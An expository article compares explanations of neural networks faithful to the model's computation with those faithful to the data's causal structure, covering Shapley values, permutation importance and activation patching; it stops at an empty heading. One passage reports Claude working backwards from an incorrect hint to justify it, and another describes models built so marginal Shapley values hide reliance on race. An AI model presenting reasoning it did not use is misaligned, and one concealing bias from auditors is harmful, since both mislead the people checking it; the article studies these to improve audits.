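# What an explanation of a neural network should be faithful to: the network's causal pathways or the causal structure of the data

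## Two causal systems behind one prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the function's outputs come close to known answers, such as the diagnosis that goes with a set of blood tests or the next word of a text. People who build these networks or are affected by their decisions often want to know why a network gave a particular output. Research on this question is called explainable AI or interpretability. Some methods score each input by how much it contributed to the output, some trace the computation through the network's inner layers, and some describe how an input would have to differ for the output to change.

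Two such methods can disagree about the same prediction without either being mistaken, because a prediction has two sets of causes. The first is the data-generating process, the causal process in the world that produces both the features (the model's inputs) and the target (the quantity someone wants to predict). For example, a disease raises a patient's blood sugar, a laboratory measures it, and the result is entered in a record. The second is the network's computation, which transforms the record through a series of layers into an output, the network's estimate of the target. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) joins the two processes into one chain, in which states of the world cause the data features and the data features cause the prediction. An explanation can be right about one part of that chain and wrong about the other, and researchers disagree about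 which part it has to get right.

### Causal models and interventions

Both camps describe causes with structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution for the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, without the noise. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob's setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. Meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph, which shows which variables depend on which, but not how much.

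The equations count as causal because they come with a rule for interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. It replaces the equation for X with that constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low without touching the knob. The meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high. A person who only saw a low flame on a working grill would conclude that the knob was on low, because a variable's value is evidence about its causes unless an intervention set it.

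*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) uses gum disease to illustrate confounders, mediators and colliders, three positions a variable can have in a causal graph. A confounder causes two other variables and so makes them correlate. For example, people with more bookshelves have less gum disease because a higher socioeconomic position brings both shelves and dental care. A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, such as knowledge of oral hygiene, which socioeconomic position affects and which in turn affects gum disease. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Gum disease is a collider because both poor plaque control and a faulty immune response cause it.

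Colliders produce the least intuitive results, because conditioning on a collider creates an association between causes that are otherwise independent. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with a given value of that variable, or adjusting for it in the analysis. For example, plaque control and immune response may be independent in the general population but correlated among people who have gum disease, because a patient who cleans well and still has the disease very probably has a faulty immune response.

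None of this matters much to someone who only wants good forecasts. A trained model can use yellow fingertips to predict gum disease. Bashir and colleagues point out that they may predict it well, but that the causal question is what would happen if the patient stopped smoking.

### A breakfast, a blood test and a predictor

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The reading follows the (deliberately simplified) equation

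G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where G is glucose, C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y equals 1 with probability 0.15. U has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the three are independent of one another. Breakfast and diabetes each raise glucose and neither affects the other, so the graph is C → G ← Y, with G as a collider.

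Now fit a model that predicts Y from G and C. The figures from here on come from working through the published equation here, not from Martin and Haufe's own results. The simplest case is the best linear predictor, the weighted sum of G and C with the smallest average squared error. Define R = G − 0.4C − 85, which is the glucose reading with the baseline and the breakfast taken out. By the equation above, R = 40Y + U. Any linear function of G and C is also a linear function of R and C. Since C is independent of both R and Y, it contributes nothing once R is in the formula, and the weight on R is the covariance of R and Y divided by the variance of R:

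(40 × 0.1275) / (40² × 0.1275 + 10²) = 5.1 / 304 ≈ 0.0168

Here 0.1275 is the variance of Y, or 0.15 × 0.85. Writing R out again in terms of G and C gives the output

Ŷ ≈ −1.377 + 0.0168G − 0.0067C

Carbohydrate gets a negative weight, although breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient has diabetes. The formula subtracts breakfast's contribution from the glucose reading, which leaves a cleaner signal of the disease. Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but useful for cancelling noise in another feature.

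### The network is a causal model too

The fitted formula has its own causal structure, in which G and C each affect the output but C does not affect G. Anyone can therefore enter any pair of values for them, including pairs that no patient would have. In the world, however, C raises G. Much of the trouble with explaining this predictor comes from this difference.

The same description fits a network of any size. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a small one as three equations:

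H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Ŷ = f₃(H₂)

The input X comes from outside the network. H₁ and H₂ are activations, the numbers that the inner layers compute, and the weights fix the functions f₁, f₂ and f₃. The network adds no randomness, so the only uncertainty is which input arrives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats the network and a distribution of inputs together as the structural causal model. Researchers can easily intervene on this model by setting a neuron to zero, swapping a group of neurons for a simpler calculation, or patching, which means recording an activation on one input and pasting it into a run on another.

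McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe analysing a language model as "almost the opposite" of causal analysis in the real world. They know the model's causal structure exactly, down to each parameter, and can read every variable at once and run long chains of interventions quickly. But the model they studied has 7 billion parameters, and apart from the inputs and outputs, its variables have no obvious meaning. Researchers therefore look for a causal abstraction, a simple causal model whose variables and interventions match those of the network. Even with full access to the network, more than one such model may fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so incompatible accounts can fit equally well.

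McGrath and colleagues also make clear that treating a network as a causal model does not imply that the network forms a causal model of its training data. The breakfast predictor, for example, is a causal system and predicts as well as any linear formula can, but it has no arrow from breakfast to glucose.

Unlike the network's variables, those of the data-generating process often have plain names, such as income or smoking, but nobody can read off the equations, and experiments are scarce. Bashir and colleagues list ethical, practical and logistical reasons why medical researchers often have to rely on observation instead of randomised trials. More observational data will not always settle what causes what. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that the same regression coefficient can arise from confounding, mediation or conditioning on a collider. Karimi (2026), in *Position*,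 adds that even with unlimited data, methods for discovering causal structure often end with a class of graphs that imply the same statistical dependencies.

A chain A → B → D and a common cause A ← B → D belong to one such class. In both, A and D correlate, but the correlation disappears once B is known. The breakfast graph is an exception because C and Y are independent overall but become dependent given G, which is the pattern a collider produces. Even there, a hospital with only a table of C, G and Y could not rule out that some unrecorded habit causes both large breakfasts and high glucose. It would need an experiment or an assumption to know how changing breakfast would affect the reading.

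### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for judging explanations come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, often because it fits what they already know about the subject. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it.

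Jacovi and Goldberg also show how easily a test can confuse the two. Suppose a system explains its answers to trivia questions by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at the task, even though the highlighted words had played no special part in any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human ratings of the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, because an explanation should cover the model's errors as well. They want faithfulness graded by degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and will differ from it on some input. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), says researchers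 rely on proxies for faithfulness that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

(The word has an unrelated technical meaning in causal inference, where a graph is faithful if every independence in the data corresponds to a missing or blocked path in the graph. Martin and Haufe use it that way.)

"A large breakfast lowers the score" is a faithful explanation of the breakfast predictor, though a doctor who takes the score for a risk of disease will find it absurd. "Breakfast is irrelevant to diabetes" is plausible and true of the patients, but it is unfaithful to the predictor, since the formula subtracts 0.0067 for every unit of carbohydrate. So by the standard definition, "faithful" means faithful to the model. No definition settles whether an explanation that is faithful in this sense serves the doctor better.

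### Three effects of one change

A single patient can illustrate the disagreement. The patient has eaten 60 units of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 129, and the predictor outputs 0.38. The question of what 50 more units of carbohydrate would do has three interpretations, and the labels for them are this text's own.

The input effect is the change in the output when someone edits one input and keeps the others fixed. Changing C from 60 to 110 in the record while keeping G at 129 lowers the output to 0.05, an input effect of about −0.34.

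The world-to-output effect is the change in the output when something changes in the world and its consequences reach all the inputs. If the patient really eats 50 more units, glucose rises by 0.4 × 50 = 20, to 149. The higher reading adds 0.34 to the output and the larger breakfast subtracts 0.34, so the output stays at 0.38.

The outcome effect is the change in the real target. Breakfast does not cause diabetes in this model, so the effect is 0.

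Suppose that an infusion raises the patient's glucose by 20 units, with breakfast unchanged. The output rises from 0.38 to 0.72. With glucose, by contrast, editing the record by hand gives the same result, because C does not depend on G and does not change in either case. The effect on the outcome is again 0, because in the equation diabetes raises glucose but glucose does not cause diabetes.

| Change | Input effect | World-to-output effect | Outcome effect |
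|---|---|---|---|
| 50 more units of C | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 more units of G | +0.34 | +0.34 | 0 |

The linear formula is crude for a yes-or-no target and can even give outputs below 0 or above 1, but the same cancellation occurs in the best predictor of any shape, which Martin and Haufe also give, because it depends on the inputs only through G − 0.4C. For the same patient, this predictor gives a probability of 0.15. This equals the starting probability because the reading lies exactly halfway between what that breakfast would typically produce in a healthy patient and in a diabetic one. Editing C alone lowers the probability almost to 0, eating the larger breakfast leaves it at 0.15, and the infusion raises it above 0.99. The sizes of the effects differ considerably from those in the table, but the signs and the zeros are the same.

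### What a Shapley value reports

Practitioners seldom compute any of these three quantities by name. A more common choice is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output, and a well-established form of it is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. In the version that Martin and Haufe analyse, the score of a feature X is

φ(X) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( E[Y | X, S] − E[Y | S] )

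The sum runs over every set S of the other features, n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference on the right is how much learning X changes the expected value of the target for someone who already knows S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, the ones ahead of X are exactly those in S. The Shapley value of X is therefore its average contribution over all orderings of the features.

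With two features there are only two orders, and the score for carbohydrate is

φ(C) = ½ ( E[Y | C] − E[Y] ) + ½ ( E[Y | C, G] − E[Y | G] )

The first half is zero because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. The second half conditions on G, the collider, and is generally not zero. If we use the best linear predictor for each set of known features, the patient with C = 60 and G = 129 gets +0.029 for carbohydrate and +0.206 for glucose. The carbohydrate score is slightly positive because an average breakfast does little to explain a high glucose reading. After the larger breakfast, with C = 110 and G = 149, the scores are −0.097 and +0.332. Both pairs add up to 0.235, the difference between the model's output for this patient and the average of 0.15.

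The score for carbohydrate has thus changed sign, although the output and the disease have not changed. The score matches none of the three effects in the table, before or after the breakfast. Martin and Haufe propose a variant, cc-Shapley, which sets the other features by intervention instead of conditioning on them and gives carbohydrate a score of zero. Other versions keep the averaging but replace the target with the model's own output, which raises the problem of what values to give the model for the features that are still missing.

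Readers still often mistake published attribution scores for effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects typical claims from applied papers, such as that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score, and finds that no standard attribution method supports them without strong extra assumptions about the data-generating process. The counterfactual explanations that companies might give to rejected loan applicants can be misread in a similar way. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that these explanations concern the predicted outcome, whereas causal inference concerns the real one, so they can recommend changes that achieve nothing. For example, a patient told that more carbohydrate lowers the diabetes score could eat more of it without changing either the score or the disease.

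The literature has several names for this split. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes it, for Shapley values, as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". *FADO* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature helps to predict the outcome (predictive attribution) from whether intervening on it would change the outcome (causal attribution). Raising the formula's carbohydrate input by 50 units changes its output by −0.34. Eating 50 more units at a real breakfast would change the formula's output by 0 and would also have an effect of 0 on diabetes. Both sides can accept all three figures, but they disagree about which one an explanation of the prediction should report.

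## The case for explaining what the model does with its inputs

A model computes each prediction only from the numbers in its inputs. One camp concludes that an explanation should report how those inputs affect the prediction, and treats the features' influence on one another in the world as a separate subject.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), give the example of a moving company that uses software to help choose whom to hire. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the decisions. Which one the software uses matters legally, because the company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. Suppose the software approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random value, and the number approved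 does not change. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, women's hiring increases by 20%. The decisions about women therefore depend on lifting ability and not on the gender entry.

The correlation between a feature and a model's output does not show whether the model uses that feature. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income from census data, once with gender among the inputs and once without. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it, while their measure of gender's influence fell from 0.036 to 0. The influence had to be 0 by definition, because editing an input that the model does not have cannot change its output, so the more informative result is that the correlation hardly changed.

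### Real features and recorded inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains why the analyst did not need to know the cause of the difference in lifting ability between men and women. The paper treats the real features of a person or object, X̃ⱼ, as separate variables from the matching numbers fed to the algorithm, Xⱼ. In ordinary use the two are equal because each input is copied from the real feature, so the arrows run X̃ⱼ → Xⱼ → Ŷ. The real features may affect one another in any way, but no arrow runs from one input to another.

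In the breakfast example, a doctor can edit the carbohydrate figure in the record without changing what the patient ate. The doctor can then see how the model's output changes without knowing whether breakfast raises glucose, glucose drives appetite, or some habit affects both.

This argument supports conclusions about the model's output, but not about the target. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that a non-zero average input effect identifies the direct causes of the target under strict conditions. These include that the model matches the probabilities in the data exactly, that no relevant variable is missing, and that no feature is an effect of the target. The breakfast predictor fails the last condition because diabetes raises glucose.

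### Two ways to leave an input out

Shapley values need the model's output when only some of the inputs are known, but a formula cannot run with blanks. Let S be the set of known inputs, with values x_S, and let R be the rest. The usual solution is to fill in R many times and average the outputs. There are two common ways to do it:

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

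Suppose the known input is a breakfast of 110 units. The conditional average fills in glucose readings from patients who ate 110 units, and the marginal average fills in readings from all patients. The Shapley formula then applies to v as before. When the features are independent, both versions give the same scores.

Janzing and colleagues show that the marginal average is the result of an intervention on the inputs. The intervention do(X_S = x_S) replaces Xⱼ = X̃ⱼ with Xⱼ = xⱼ for each input in S and leaves every other equation alone. Since no input affects another, the inputs in R go on copying the real features. They keep their usual joint distribution P(x_R), including any correlations among themselves. The expected output is therefore

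E[Ŷ | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ f(x_S, x_R) P(x_R) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where the sum runs over all values of x_R. The conditional average has P(x_R | x_S) in place of P(x_R). It treats the known values as evidence about the others, as though someone had observed x_S instead of setting it.

In the marginal calculation for the linear breakfast predictor, adding carbohydrate to the known inputs always changes the average output by −0.0067 × (C − 60), where 60 is the mean of C. The patient who ate an average breakfast gets a carbohydrate score of 0. After the larger breakfast of 110 units, the score is −0.34, which is the input effect of 50 more units. The conditional calculation gave +0.029 and −0.097, neither of which matched any effect.

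Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP package in 2017, defined its scores by the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal average, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the approximation. Practice has largely followed their recommendation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, default to the marginal average.

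### Credit for an input that the model ignores

The main argument against the conditional version comes from an example with two features that always have the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. When both features are 1, the averages are as follows.

| Known inputs | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
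| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional score for x₂ is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = +1/4 when both features are 1, and −1/4 when both are 0. The marginal score is ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 in either case. The difference comes entirely from the row in which only x₂ is known. Knowing that x₂ is 1 tells us that x₁ is also 1, which determines the output, but setting the input x₂ to 1 doesn't change the output.

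*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) had already described this problem as a failure of the Dummy axiom. An input i is a dummy if f gives the same output for any two values of i, whatever the values of the other inputs. The axiom requires every dummy to score zero. The Shapley value is supposed to guarantee this, and the conditional version does satisfy the axiom in its original form, which is about the set function v. In the table, v depends on whether x₂ is known, so x₂ is not a dummy for v. But people who cite the axiom to support an explanation usually want it to hold for f.

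*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the conditional scores for a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a weight of β, the first still gets a score of ρβx₁/2, so even a small correlation can give an unused feature a nonzero score. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

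Sundararajan and Najmi examined a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of its ten features, yet the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. Part of that may be an artefact of estimation. If a patient's value on each feature is unique in the data, conditioning on any one feature leaves only that patient, and the method splits the credit equally among all ten. Smoothing the data helps, but the scores then depend on how much the analyst smooths.

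Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these add less to the case than the example does. They repeatedly fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data and compared both kinds of score with a "true" attribution, the feature's weight times its distance from its mean. The marginal scores came closer. But for a linear model this "true" attribution is the marginal Shapley value, as the breakfast calculation shows, so the comparison was circular.

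Defenders of the conditional version can accept the 1/4 and deny that it is a mistake. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the two questions, the conditional score concerns how the expected prediction changes on observing a feature, and the marginal score concerns how it changes on forcing one. Observing x₂ does tell an onlooker what the model will output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) accordingly rewrites the Dummy axiom so that a feature must score zero only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on it. Under that wording x₂ is no dummy. This is a coherent position, but it gives up on telling the auditor which entries the model uses. (Chen and colleagues, with experiments on loans and genes, let the choice depend on the purpose.)

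### Inputs that never occur

The marginal calculation gives x₂ a score of zero only by running the model on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. A second model, g(x₁, x₂) = x₂, gives the same output as f on every input that can occur, but the marginal calculation gives x₂ all the credit and x₁ none.

A method that uses only possible inputs must give f and g the same scores. If it also satisfies the Dummy axiom, x₂ scores zero because f ignores it, and x₁ scores zero because g ignores it. The scores then add up to zero, but they are supposed to add up to the difference between the output and its average, which here is 1/2 or −1/2. Every method must therefore give up at least one of these three requirements.

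With real data, the impossible inputs can be absurd. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that a test of how much a model relies on pregnancy status would run it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They are criticizing permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. Like marginal Shapley values, it breaks the link between a feature and the other features.

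Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known linear equation with ten features, the first five of which had equal weights. When they made the first two features strongly correlated, importance scores based on shuffling ranked those two above the other three in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, and often above a feature with a larger weight. The scores for a linear regression kept the right order. The errors arose because shuffling moved cases away from the training data. If two features rise and fall together, the training data lie along a diagonal, and shuffling one feature moves cases into the empty corners. A tree has no data there, so it predicts the average of training cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. The neural networks' predictions differed more from one another the further the cases were from the training data.

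Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the same objection to marginal Shapley values. Training constrains a model only near the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real cases lie, so they regard scores computed elsewhere as worthless. They built a test in which every normal case had 20 readings near 0 or 20 readings near 1, while an outlier had its first five readings at the opposite end from the rest. A detector found every outlier. A correct explanation would give the five displaced readings the five highest scores. The marginal scores did not do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds when it had the most. Computing the marginal scores had spliced together two normal cases, which produced artificial outliers. Conditional scores went wrong far less often.

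That standard describes how the data arose, so a strict defender of input effects could reject it. But the user of an outlier detector still wants to know how the data arose.

More recently, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also call importance scores from unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose restricted alternatives. Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other remedies, retraining the model without the feature. Retraining avoids testing the model on feature combinations that are missing from the data, but it produces a different model, so the drop in accuracy shows how replaceable the feature is, not what the original model does with it.

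### Does it matter what the model does there?

The natural reply is that a function has a value at (1, 0) too. If a random forest's output changes sharply when someone pairs a high x₁ with a low x₂, that is a fact about the forest, even if the forest reflects the data badly. The fact can be useful, because records contain typing errors, people tamper with inputs, and a model may be applied to a population unlike the one it was trained on. Janzing and colleagues open their paper with image classifiers that fail after tiny adversarial changes, and the improbability of the altered images would not excuse those failures. Rozenfeld accordingly treats the marginal method's extrapolation as a practical flaw to be repaired, and the conditional method's crediting of unused features as a conceptual flaw.

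The reply also deals with part of a test on census data by Frye and colleagues. They trained a network to predict income, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero. Frye and colleagues call this hidden dependence. But if the fine-tuned network now infers sex from other entries, the zero is correct for the sex entry, and the influence should appear in the scores for those other entries. Datta and colleagues had warned that removing a protected attribute does not prevent discrimination. In their income classifier, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men's and women's results.

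Marginal Shapley values can misrepresent how some models use their inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes classifiers that rely solely on a sensitive feature such as race for every realistic input but behave differently on unrealistic ones. Marginal Shapley values depend partly on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, which the method creates by splicing together feature values from different people. An adversary can choose those outputs so that race gets a value of zero, even though the model relies solely on race for every actual applicant.

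Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, examines a case in which X₁ follows a standard normal distribution and X₂ is 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the output equals X₁ when X₁ is negative and 3X₁ when it is positive. Several models fit this perfectly and differ only for impossible pairs, such as a negative X₁ with X₂ = 1. For a case with X₁ = −2, Rozenfeld's formulas give these marginal scores:

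| Model | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Equation X₁ + 2X₁X₂, which continues both lines | −3.40 | +0.60 |
| Decision tree that splits on X₂ first and stays flat beyond its data | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Decision tree that never splits on X₂ | −2.80 | 0 |

The score for X₂ can be positive, negative or zero, even though the models give the same output for every case that could occur. Each row correctly describes its own model, but which row an analyst gets depends on the type of model and, for trees, on chance details of the fitting. Someone who wants to know why this case got an output of −2 learns little from the differences between the rows.

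The marginal score is reliable for showing that a model ignores an input, since an ignored input scores zero wherever the function is evaluated. It is also reliable when the features are close to independent, or when the analyst knows how the model extrapolates, as with a linear formula. It is least reliable for flexible models with strongly correlated features, and many of the models people most want explained are of this kind. An explanation's clarity is not evidence of its reliability. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws each missing input separately, which produces impossible combinations even more often.

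Rozenfeld's remedy is to compare each case only with similar ones. A model of French motor insurance claims, trained on data from about 680,000 policies, used the driver's age and a bonus-malus score, a rating that starts at 100. Most drivers over 35 have a score near 50, but drivers under 24 have had little time to move away from 100. The standard marginal calculation therefore runs the model on many young drivers with excellent scores, who hardly exist. Rozenfeld instead drew the comparison cases from drivers of the same age. Bonus-malus contributions then depended strongly on age, whereas the contribution of a score near 50 had not varied with age in the standard calculation.

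Comparing drivers only with others of the same age leaves no contribution for age. Rozenfeld assigns age the remaining differences between age groups, reasoning that age affects the bonus-malus score and not the other way round. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the same procedure gives X₂ a score of zero if X₁ determines X₂, and generally a non-zero score if X₂ determines the sign of X₁. These results agree with those of causal Shapley values, which build a causal graph into the calculation. The repair therefore requires knowing which real feature affects the other, and Janzing and colleagues had made that knowledge unnecessary by separating the features from the inputs.

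## The case for tracing the pathways inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the computations inside a network. Input effects are not enough to identify these, because different computations can produce the same function. One network could reproduce the breakfast predictor by first computing R = G − 0.4C − 85 and then calculating 0.05 + 0.0168R. Another could multiply G by 0.0168 and C by −0.0067 in separate neurons, then add the results to a constant. The two networks would give the same output for every pair of inputs, so they would have the same input effects and the same Shapley values, but only the first would contain a number that stands for glucose corrected for breakfast.

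The practical argument for tracing the route is that nobody can test a network on every input. If two networks did agree on every possible input, they would behave differently only if someone altered them. A language model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" because it first identifies the state as Texas, or because it memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Both routes give the right answer, but memorising a sentence about Dallas doesn't help the model answer correctly for a town that the training data seldom mention.

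Tracing the route can also show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave the company's model Claude a hard maths problem and an incorrect hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. Deleting the hint would also reveal that Claude's answer depended on it, but only someone who already suspected the hint would think to delete it.

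### Matching the output and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. An explanation that began by computing R would match all the second breakfast network's outputs but get its steps wrong.

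Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the stricter standard so that they can explain how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle cases it has not seen. Someone who knows only a model's inputs and outputs has only its track record as a reason to trust it.

The word "mechanistic" has several meanings in this field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that the narrowest technical meaning covers only research that finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations. It excludes tests that use only inputs and outputs, as well as studies that merely correlate activations with inputs. Such correlational studies often use a probe, a small model trained to read some piece of information from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a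 probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

### Patching an activation

Activation patching is the basic experiment of this kind. For the Dallas prompt it could go as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and note the score it gives each possible next word.
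2. Run the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and record the activations at one place in the network, such as the output of a certain layer.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite the activations at that place with the recorded ones. Let the later layers compute from there as usual.
4. Compare the new scores with those from step 1.

McGrath and colleagues write the new scores as π(x | do(A = a(x′))), where x is the first prompt, x′ is the second, and A is the activation that the experimenter overwrites. If "Sacramento" overtakes "Austin", the activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer. That may not be very informative, because the whole output of an early layer contains nearly everything about the Oakland prompt. Pasting it in would produce "Sacramento" whichever route the model takes afterwards.

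*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective version of the experiment. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Its individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model that imitates the neurons with 30 million "features", units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that lead the model to name a capital. These results support a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although the researchers also found a more direct route operating alongside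 it.

### Testing an algorithm with three numbers

An interchange intervention uses patching to test a complete hypothesis about what the network computes, expressed as a simplified causal model called a causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. They suppose that the network first computes S = x + y at some location and then computes S + z.

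The first step is to intervene on the hypothesis. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Setting S to 9 while processing the base input gives 9 + 3 = 12. The second step is to do the same to the network by running it on (4, 5, 6), copying the activations at the location, and pasting them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds x + y and the rest of the network uses it as the hypothesis describes, the network will output 12.

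But an output of 12 would not show that the location holds x + y. If it held y + z, the result would be 1 + 11 = 12, and if it held x + z, the result would be 10 + 2 = 12. Each number in this source input is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A source input of (4, 6, 9) separates the hypotheses:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
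|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. A high accuracy indicates which quantity the location holds and how later steps use it, whereas an attribution score gives only a single number for the location's contribution.

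The algorithm's variables seldom correspond to individual neurons. *Distributed* interchange interventions, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally, first translate the activations into a new set of coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates and translate back. A common search method learns a rotation that makes the swaps succeed as often as possible, while leaving the network's weights alone. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method on the language model Llama and concludes that Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. (Researchers can also train the network itself so that the swaps succeed, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).)

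Real networks are less tidy than the example. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10 without error. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In between, none of the partial sums fitted completely, though x + y fitted better than the other two, probably because the model processes text from left to right and can already use x when it reaches y. The hypothesis that the activations determine the complete sum succeeded at every layer, but it does not specify the intermediate steps.

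Pîslar and colleagues point out that a hypothesis that passes 70% of its tests could be mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest that the network computes in different ways for different inputs, and they assign each input to the algorithm that fits it best. On a second task, which involved logical expressions, one combination of algorithms accounted for 75% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, compared with 50% or less for each algorithm alone. They assigned the remaining inputs to a hypothesis with no intermediate steps, which effectively leaves those inputs unexplained.

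### When another layer compensates

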